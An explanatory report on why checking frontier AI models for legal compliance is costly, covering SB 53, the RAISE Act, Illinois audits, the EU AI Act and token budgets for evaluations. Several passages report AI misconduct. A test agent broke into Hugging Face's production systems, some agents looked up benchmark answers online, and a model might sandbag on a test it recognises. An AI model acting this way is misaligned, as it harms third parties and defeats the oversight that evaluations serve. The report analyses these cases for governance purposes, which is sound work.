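# The cost of evaluating and auditing AI models as a limit on enforcing AI rules

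## What must be checked, by whom, and at whose expense?

Several governments now have laws aimed at the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Whether these laws change what the companies do depends partly on whether anyone can detect violations. That takes computing power, people with scarce skills, and access to a model that usually only its maker has. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), from the technology news site TNW, the standing objection to schemes for outside checking is that they are impossible or unaffordable.

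A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026, and its maker is a frontier developer. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later rounds of training (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

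An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model some computer systems with known weaknesses, for instance, and count how many it breaks into. OpenAI was running an evaluation of hacking ability in the summer of 2026 when the system under test found a real loophole and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Hugging Face had already noticed the break-in and stopped it, and OpenAI took another five days to realise that its own test was the source. (So even the developer, with full access, can be late to learn what its models have done.)

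An *audit* is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard. It may include evaluations, but it need not. For example, if a company's safety plan requires a senior officer to approve every release, an auditor who asks to see the approvals for the last four releases is doing an audit without testing a model. These terms are used loosely. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), groups assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying together as third-party assessment.

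### Cheap to obey, expensive to check

A rule on AI creates two kinds of cost. *Compliance cost* is what a developer spends or forgoes to obey the rule. *Verification cost* is what a regulator or auditor spends to find out whether the developer obeyed. Under the same rule, one can be tiny and the other very large, a difference that is hidden when both are grouped as "the burden of regulation".

SB 53, for example, forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A company might announce that its new model cannot give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Obeying the ban costs the company almost nothing, since it only has to avoid making claims it has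 no grounds for.

Checking whether the announcement is true is a much bigger job for the Attorney General's office. It needs biologists to devise the tasks, an agreed standard for expert-level help, and enough computing power for the model to attempt the tasks properly. Even a clear finding that the statement was false would not establish a violation, because the ban exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. Somebody also has to read the company's internal test results and work out what it knew.

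By contrast, some AI results are easy to check. Tech Policy Press describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied proofs that a computer can check. Experts can spend decades failing to find such a proof, but anyone can download these and verify them in minutes. Nobody can yet produce a similarly checkable proof that a model is safe to release.

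Reducing the cost of writing safety reports therefore need not reduce the cost of checking them. A standard template would save every developer some time, but the Attorney General would know no more about whether the reports are true.

### What an enforcer has to establish

How expensive a rule is to check depends mostly on what fact the enforcer has to establish. Rules on AI call for roughly four sorts of fact:

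1. A document exists.
2. The developer followed the practice that its document describes.
3. The model lacks a dangerous ability.
4. A safeguard works.

Checking that a document covers the required topics is clerical work. SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework must cover, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. A competent reader could check a published framework against the list in an afternoon. The main complication is that developers may redact trade secrets and security details, so the public copy can be less informative than the unredacted one.

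To learn whether a company followed its framework, the checker needs access to its internal records and staff. The evidence consists of test logs, meeting minutes and employees' memories, and the company's own staff produced most of it. Reviewing it takes weeks of skilled work and a good deal of cooperation. The job is still bounded because it concerns past events, such as whether the company ran a promised test before release.

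Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one, which takes only a single success. Even if every attempt fails, a tester with better prompts, better tools or more computing power might still have succeeded. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and it accounts for much of the effort in a serious evaluation. A finding that a model lacks an ability also goes out of date whenever the developer modifies the model or somebody builds better software around it. The finding also depends on the test measuring the right thing, and CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

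Safeguards are harder still to test, at least when the question is whether they hold up against determined people. An attacker can study a filter that blocks questions about weapons and then choose a method to get around it, so the tester has to imitate future attackers. The tester also has to find out what the model would do without the filter, which requires much of the ability test, because the filter is only useful if the model could otherwise do harm. A developer can change the filter at any time without releasing a new model, and earlier results may then no longer apply.

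This ordering does not always hold. A skilled attacker who breaks a safeguard in an hour has shown at little expense that it does not work. Showing that a safeguard is sound, or that a model lacks a given capability, costs much more, and a regulator needs such a finding before it can say that a developer has complied.

Someone must also first establish whether the law covers a given developer. This can depend on how much computing went into a training run, which outsiders cannot directly observe. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. SB 53 instructs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to aim for ones "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

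### Who does the checking now

As of December 2026, two of the four main laws are in operation and two are about to start.

In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office checks whether makers of general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. Their duties under the Act have applied since 2 August 2025. These include technical documentation and a summary of the training data, and, for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, also evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The AI Office could not enforce these duties for the first year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

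On paper, this is the only one of the four laws that lets a public authority test a model itself to check whether the developer has complied. However, the AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred first tool, and it turns to its formal powers if these fail. A panel of 60 independent experts, in place since June 2026, can also issue an alert about a risky model, which, according to TNW, activates the Commission's powers to investigate.

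California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Attorney General enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

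The "trust but verify" design goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report from November on how to implement SB 53, explains how the design divides the work. Companies design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they hold much of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

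SB 53 clearly relies on trust but provides little means of verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute protects whistleblowers and lets the Attorney General sue, but it provides for no audits or routine inspections. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2025 report, view the law more favorably but still write that California "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

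The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by mandating transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed prescriptive rules to keep up. That seems a fair argument about what to put in a rule, but it leaves open how anyone would learn that a company's published account is wrong.

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a registry of AI auditors by 2029 (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Neither law requires developers to be audited, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Later that month, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory verification.

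New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of SB 53, but with a better-funded regulator. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services to run the law and charges large developers a proportional share of the office's costs. Negotiators dropped an earlier requirement for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

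Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts only in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From then on, each large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a shift from transparency to verification.

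The size of this shift depends on what the auditor has to establish. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls, a term missing from the Act's list of definitions. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The developer pays the auditor and, as in New York, a share of the state agency's costs.

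The Act does not require the auditor to run tests on a model. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards, so most of the work is checking whether the developer followed its practice. An auditor will have little to check if the developer's framework contains few commitments.

Auditors may still face the harder questions because of what developers promise in their frameworks. All three state laws require large developers to describe the thresholds at which they consider a capability dangerous and the mitigations they then apply. If a developer promises not to release any model above a certain threshold without effective safeguards, an auditor who takes that promise seriously has to ask whether the model was below the threshold or whether the safeguards work. Paperwork can't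 settle these questions, because they are about the model's behaviour. An Illinois audit could therefore be fairly cheap or very expensive, depending on how much the auditor relies on the company's own test results.

### Computing, people and access

The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion shows some of what a thorough check involves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined what OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) had done. According to TNW, there were about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, far too many for a small team to read. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in OpenAI credits.

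The human work took six days instead of the two METR had planned, and it was still rushed. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called it a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge complained that flawed tools were used to supplement "completely inadequate human time".

The third expense is access to the model and the records, including the legal right to demand them. OpenAI cooperated with METR and donated the credits. The model that read the records belonged to the same family as the agents under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that its output was deceptive. An inquiry independent of OpenAI would have needed another source of money, another model, and perhaps a subpoena.

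This was one investigation of an unusual incident, and $400,000 is the retail value of the credits, so the figure does not establish a standard price for audits. It does help show why verification cost is a concern. In a hypothetical example, an agency has $2 million a year for checks, five developers release four models each, and every check costs $400,000. The agency can examine only five of the twenty releases. If better tools reduce the price to $100,000, it can examine all of them.

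Suppose developers' compliance costs fall by half but the price of a check stays the same. The developers have less reason to cheat, but the agency still examines only five releases out of twenty, and a rival company or a foreign government has no better evidence than before that the other fifteen followed the rules. This is the argument that cheaper checking could make binding rules credible where cheaper compliance alone would not.

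A proposed US framework shows how the cost of evaluation can limit enforcement, and also where that argument might fail. It centres on a mandatory evaluation before release by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so cheaper and faster tests would help. But the proposal gives CAISI no power to block a release. Even with enough money to finish every evaluation on time, CAISI could not stop a developer from releasing a model it had found to be seriously dangerous.

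## How much computing does a frontier evaluation need?

Computing is the easiest part of a thorough check to price. An outside tester normally pays the developer for access to the model, at a rate set per token, a small piece of text often no longer than a word. The developer charges for every token the model reads or writes, including any reasoning it writes before it acts.

Agents use a lot of tokens because the model processes earlier work again at each step. An agent needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the record of the work so far, and the model writes its next move. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the record is 200,000 tokens long after 200 steps, but the model has processed about 20 million in total.

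The whole bill is roughly

cost = tasks × attempts per task × (tokens per attempt × price per token + grading + processor time)

Grading costs almost nothing when a program can check the answer, for example by running the agent's code against a set of tests. It costs more when another model has to mark a long piece of work, or when the tester wants to know how the agent got its result, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in did. If the task itself involves training a model or running experiments, the tester also has to rent graphics processors by the hour. In a July note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) includes the cost of such experiments in the total, along with the cost of tokens.

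### A worked bill

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. AISI's mid-2026 paper *More compute, more capability* covers 78 of these exercises. If a tester gives each attempt a *token budget* (a cap on what the model may read and write) of 50 million tokens and pays an average of $5 per million, one attempt at each exercise uses at most 3.9 billion tokens in total and costs at most $19,500.

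One attempt per task is rarely enough, because an agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time with nothing changed. Ten attempts per task raise the maximum cost to $195,000. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI used for its earlier estimates, the same suite costs at most $975 for one attempt per task and $9,750 for ten. Choosing the lower cap cuts the maximum cost by a factor of 20 but hides some of what the model can do.

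Actual bills come in well under these ceilings. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, a run with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. A run that used its whole allowance therefore cost less than $1.20 per million tokens, about a quarter of the assumed price. Here is the same suite of 78 tasks at the different rates:

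| Cap and price | One attempt per task | Ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens, $5 per million | $975 | $9,750 |
| 50 million tokens, $5 per million | $19,500 | $195,000 |
| 50 million tokens, $60 a run (upper limit in AISI's tests) | $4,680 | $46,800 |
| 50 million tokens, $10 a run (average in AISI's tests) | $780 | $7,800 |

Part of the gap arises because many runs stop early. In an AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five sets of tasks, with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. On a set of software repairs with a 30-million-token cap, at most 8% of the runs reached the cap. The rest ended when the model solved the task or kept submitting the same answer. On a set of command-line tasks, about a third of the runs without feedback on the model's answers reached the cap.

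Caching probably explains much of the remaining gap. The provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the scaffold sends it again. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of cached tokens at around a tenth of the normal input price. This discount matters a great deal for agents, because most of what they read is the record of their own run so far.

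A 50-million-token run might include 45 million tokens of text the model has already read, 4 million of new text, and 1 million that the model writes. At GPT-5's list price in September 2025 ($1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written), this run costs about $71 without caching and $21 with it. At the price of Claude Opus 4.1, then one of the most expensive models, it costs $810 without caching and about $200 with it. With caching, $5 per million tokens was therefore a fair guess for a very expensive model in late 2025, but about twelve times too high for GPT-5.

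Caching also makes token budgets harder to compare. *Agent in a Bottle* (October 2026), a paper on whether agents can build cheap tools that capture their own abilities, counts each cached token as a tenth of a token and each written token as two. A budget of 5 million therefore lets an agent reread up to 50 million cached tokens. If a regulator writes "5 million tokens" into a testing standard without saying how to count them, the number of tokens allowed could differ tenfold.

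### What large evaluations have cost

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give the best public account of what a large evaluation costs. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000 at September 2025 token prices, or less than $2 each. Even so, they skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000, half the cost of all the other runs combined.

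These runs were short by current standards. The logs hold about 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per run, so a single attempt with a 50-million-token cap can be more than 400 times as long. The $40,000 is a reasonable guide to the cost of comparing many models on everyday tasks, but a poor one for testing whether one model can carry out a long cyberattack.

Across the nine benchmarks, the average cost of running one model ranged from $13 to over $450. Costs vary more within a single benchmark. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), by April 2026 one pass through GAIA, a set of questions that combine web search with reasoning, cost from $7.80 to $2,829. For a set of 50 software repairs, the range was $4 to $1,600.

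Much of this comes from the model's price. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per token read as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the scaffold matters too. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that models did the same or worse at a higher reasoning setting in 21 of 36 comparisons. An expensive evaluation can be a wasteful one, so an agency can't judge an auditor's thoroughness from the computing bill.

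The costs above are for one run per task. Hugging Face estimates that the leaderboard would cost about $320,000 with eight. Repeated runs are useful because a single run can overstate how reliable an agent is. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities needs to know whether a model can succeed even once, since one success in eight may be enough to do harm, but it still has to pay for all eight runs.

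A mistake can waste all the money spent on an evaluation. Kapoor and colleagues used a model to read the logs after their runs and found that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark it was being tested on. They had to discard those results, which they had already paid for. They also discovered that some agents had looked up the answers online instead of doing the work.

Some benchmarks also require processor time. In PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Hugging Face estimates that the whole evaluation costs around $9,500, including about $8,000 for the agent's tokens and $1,320 for grading by a cheap model. Grading with a stronger model would cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in total, about twice as much as the agent's tokens. OpenAI also made a version that doesn't run the code, for groups that could not afford the full one.

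In MLE-bench, an agent enters 75 past machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours on a graphics processor for each. One pass takes 1,800 processor-hours, which cost $2,700, and tokens bring the total to about $5,500. Three passes for each of six models would cost close to $100,000. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering tasks of up to eight hours each, on one to six high-end processors, so the processor time for one pass costs $140 to $840. METR also had human experts make 71 attempts at the tasks for comparison, which must have cost far more.

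The token bills for PaperBench and MLE-bench are for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview, models from 2024, so they are not a sound basis for budgeting an evaluation of a 2026 model. The figures for processor time remain more useful, because a task that involves training a model takes hours whichever agent attempts it. *Agent in a Bottle* still allows each run up to ten hours on its own processor.

For a more current picture of a full evaluation, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, describe one with 107 tasks, five runs per task and a 50-million-token cap. That allows nearly 27 billion tokens, more than ten times the leaderboard's total, for a single model. It would cost up to $134,000 at $5 per million, but only about $5,400 if the runs averaged $10 as AISI's did. (They also found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive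 generations of models apart, which is a much easier job than finding a model's limits.)

### Longer tasks take more tokens

Token budgets have grown because agents can now do longer tasks. Evaluators often describe an agent's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need, so an agent with a one-hour time horizon at the 50% rate completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

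AISI looked at how many tokens such tasks require. It took its 78 hacking exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, found the cheapest successful run for each task, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled human would need. The result was a power law:

tokens needed ≈ constant × (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if *a* is 1.0, and five times the tokens if *a* is 0.7. Because these were the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, the pattern is unlikely to come only from agents wasting tokens.

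AISI illustrates the law with an agent that uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. These figures are best taken as loose orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the law itself. A working week is 40 times as long as an hour, so even at the top of the range it should need about 40 times the tokens, not a thousand times. Two actual cases are more useful. A simulated attack called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, where agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

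The law is also a poor guide to how many tokens a particular task will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) finds only a modest association between engineers' difficulty ratings and token use on 500 software repairs (a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement). About 7% of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. However, most of the 500 repairs are fairly short, and AISI's trend covers a wider range of lengths. The trend seems good enough for budgeting a whole suite.

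*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. That is 3.3 doublings a year, so the longest tasks that models can manage become about ten times longer each year. Under the power law, the tokens needed for a task at the frontier then grow by a factor of between 10^0.7 and 10, or roughly five- to tenfold a year.

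The doubling time is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023, which implies a four- to sevenfold yearly rise in tokens. METR's previous set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so the estimate depends partly on the tasks.

If the faster estimate holds, the token cap in the worked bill would have to rise from 50 million to between 250 and 500 million within a year to give frontier-length tasks the same chance of success. At a constant $5 per million tokens, ten passes through the suite would then cost about $1 million to $2 million, rising to $5 million to $20 million after another year.

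This is a crude extrapolation, and newer models could need less computing than it predicts if they work more efficiently. McFadyen and colleagues found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models used fewer tokens to solve the tasks they could solve. But the efficiency gains were uneven, and most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably, which pushes testers toward longer tasks and larger budgets.

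Testers often have no obvious point at which to stop raising the token budget. In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the budget improves the success rate by roughly the same amount. Going from 20 to 40 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 10 to 20 million, but takes twice as many additional tokens. One common rule is to raise the budget until scores level off, but METR points out that this leaves testers without a stopping point if scores never do.

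The security company Irregular, which ran tests alongside AISI, suggests measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. This is high at very small budgets, falls as the agent gets enough tokens to finish, and rises again once extra tokens only prolong hopeless runs. The budget where it is lowest is a sensible cap for estimating what an attack would cost a criminal. That cap seems less suitable for showing that a model lacks an ability, because a government with a large budget may not mind paying for many hopeless runs.

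Not every test needs a large budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that more spending brought more success on a benchmark of offensive hacking, but no meaningful improvement on one of defensive investigation. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget for a set of medical questions from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, and the score rose by about a third of a point on a 100-point scale. The tests that need large budgets are mostly those, such as hacking, where an agent can try something, see whether it worked, and try again.

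### Why falling prices do not rescue the tester

AI is also getting cheaper very quickly, which might offset the rising cost of evaluations. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk using price data from the research group Epoch AI, Cottier (2025) estimated that the price of any fixed level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline of about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark, whereas the higher estimates use the price per token and don't account for newer models using more tokens. The slower figure is the relevant one for evaluation, but it is very uncertain for software tasks, where there is too little data to rule out no decline at all.

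Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by 3 to 18 times a year. Both trends can hold at once. As Gundlach and colleagues explain, if computing for a model becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best score costs ten times as much. In their data, the total cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose.

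Testers of a new frontier model have to run that model at its launch price, while users who need only last year's capability can save money by switching to this year's small, cheap model. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, but anyone who had to test it at launch paid the original price.

Falling hardware prices help the tester, and Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of 30% a year for the decline. If frontier-length tasks need five to ten times as many tokens each year and hardware savings cut the price of a token by 30%, the bill still grows by a factor of 3.5 to 7 a year. This is within the range they observed, though they used fixed benchmarks and this calculation assumes tasks keep getting longer.

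If a rule concerns a fixed ability, such as completing The Last Ones, the test doesn't have to get longer every year. A regulator could keep using the same test, and newer models might complete it with fewer and cheaper tokens. Costs escalate when the regulator wants to know how far the frontier has moved, or when developers raise their own thresholds as their models improve.

Still, the falling price of a fixed ability creates a problem for testers, which is the main point of Cottier's talk. On the slower estimate, an attack that takes $5,000 of tokens today would take $500 to $1,000 next year, and far more people could afford it. A tester who sets the budget by what an ordinary criminal would spend now will miss abilities that ordinary criminals can afford a year later, so a test that gives any warning has to cost more than the misuse it is meant to predict.

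### Who runs short of computing

None of these sums is a serious burden for a frontier developer. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of released models. The $195,000 bill from the worked example is 0.004% of that $5 billion. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported spending $141 million and $216 million respectively over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, and the same bill would be 0.14% of MiniMax's total. A developer will test many versions of a model against many kinds of danger, so its yearly cost is some multiple of this, but the multiple would have to be very large for the price of computing to justify a weak test.

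Cost is a greater obstacle for university groups and journalists. Running six models through PaperBench three times each would cost over $150,000, which few academic departments can spend on one paper. Kapoor and colleagues left out a run because of its price, even though they had several large funders and free credits from OpenAI. These outsiders catch errors that nobody has hired them to look for, but free credits make them depend on the company they are checking.

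AISI's own figures, at least for hacking tests in early 2026, make it hard to believe Hugging Face's claim that government AI safety institutes also run out of money before they run into technical problems. At $10 a run, ten passes through 78 tasks cost $7,800, which would not pay a skilled engineer for long. AISI warns that the expense builds up over many tasks and repeats. Cottier guessed in 2025 that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year, which is fairly modest for a national government, though a lot for a university.

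A small regulator could run short of money sooner. The hypothetical agency from the previous section has $2 million a year and twenty releases to check. At AISI's average cost, it could run the ten-pass hacking suite on all twenty for $156,000. At $5 per million tokens, with every run reaching its cap, it could afford to test only ten releases. If token needs grow five- to tenfold each year while the price of computing falls 30%, the $156,000 bill for hacking tests alone would reach between $1.9 million and $7.6 million after two years.

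## What do cheap or rushed evaluations miss?

An agency that cannot pay such a bill can lower the token cap, make fewer attempts at each task, or stop testing after a week. Each of these tends to make the model look weaker than it is.

A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a failed attempt does not prove that the model lacks the ability. An agent that breaks into 40 of 100 practice systems can break into at least those 40, provided it did not cheat. *Underelicitation* occurs when a score falls short of the real ability because the tester did too little to draw it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with an explanation of how the testers elicited the ability.

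A regulator can't count on the developer to correct a score that is too low. A company whose model scores too high on a test of weapons knowledge will complain and ask for a rerun, but a company whose model scores too low gets to release it, and may believe the result.

### How much a small token budget hides

AISI's mid-2026 study is the fullest account of what evaluations with a low token cap miss. AISI scored models at a range of token budgets on benchmarks in hacking, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. In the main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues tested three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Every model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts the agent learned whether each answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that its answer had been saved. For hacking, AISI reused earlier runs of ten models capped at 50 million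 tokens, plus runs of five models on The Last Ones capped at 100 million.

Models solved about 8% of the narrow hacking tasks (roughly six) only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A cap cuts off the longest tasks first, so it lowers the time horizon much more than the share of tasks solved. AISI estimated that the frontier time horizon at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than the usual 50%, was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million.

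The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an earlier post on the same suite, says the longest task takes an expert 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. It also says that without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates are too high to calculate time horizons. The estimate at 50 million tokens therefore extrapolates beyond the tasks. The human times are also rough. AISI has put The Last Ones at 14 hours in one paper and about 20 in another. It seems safe to conclude that the small budget hides several hours of ability, though the exact number is uncertain.

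The token budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the smaller budget, AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Making that trend 60% steeper would cut the doubling time to about 2.9 months, though this is only an illustration because the two figures cover different periods. The trend is steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed cap hides more of each new generation's ability.

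The exception is HealthBench, where extra tokens made almost no difference. It consists of medical conversations in which a grader marks the model's answer against criteria written by physicians. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI attributes this to weak feedback, which leaves an agent with little way to check its own work.

Software lies in between. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. But published tests on these benchmarks already allow up to 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, respectively, and McFadyen and colleagues found that exceeding those limits added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points. Exceeding the usual budget added about 12 points each on advanced mathematics and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, although the mathematics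 result rests on just twelve problems. An agency with little money could therefore spend less on medical tests and use the savings for hacking tests.

### Attempts, scaffolds and training

The number of attempts matters because agents are erratic. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then

chance that *n* attempts all fail = (1 − *p*)^*n*

In AISI's tests, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. If its true success rate is 30%, a tester who made one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail, and a tester who made five would have had a 17% chance of seeing only failures. If an ability shows up in one of every twenty attempts on average, a tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of missing it, and needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance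 of seeing it at least once.

Scores also depend on what an agent is allowed to do within an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let agents submit an answer, think again and submit another, which raised scores by between 6 points (mathematics) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the agent learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. Someone following a model's advice on a laboratory procedure may not get this feedback, so a test that provides it could overstate the danger.

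Extra attempts helped even on HealthBench, where extra tokens did not. Dividing the same total budget among ten separate attempts raised the share of conversations with at least one answer above the study's pass mark from 50% to 78%. But a user who can't tell which of the ten answers is best would not get the full benefit.

A weak scaffold can hide as much of a model's ability as a small budget can. In early 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a scaffold it had optimised for o1. GPT-4.5 performed worse than o1, perhaps partly because of the scaffold. *Frontier Lag* cites 2024 work by METR in which differences in elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did. AISI's study used one simple scaffold for its main experiment, and McFadyen and colleagues call their results a conservative lower bound, so even the scores at the largest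 budgets may be too low.

The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the kind of task being tested. OpenAI's o1 solved 41% of a set of software repairs, and OpenAI wrote that better scaffolding, more computing or fine-tuning would probably raise the score. An outside tester with only the ordinary paid service may be unable to fine-tune the model, but someone who has stolen its weights can.

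Fine-tuning can also stop a model from refusing. A model that declines to discuss a pathogen may score zero on a test of its knowledge, although the knowledge is there. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which makers of general-purpose AI can sign to show how they meet the AI Act, takes this seriously. It asks developers to give evaluators the model version with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find refusals and software bugs that lower the score. (A model that recognises a test may also underperform on purpose, which is a problem with what tests measure more than with how much they cost.)

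### How long testers get

Fixing these problems takes time. A tester has to notice that the agent is failing for a silly reason, repair the scaffold, run the tasks again and read the results. An agency with more money can run a hundred tasks at once, but it still can't repair a fault in the scaffold until the first runs expose it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

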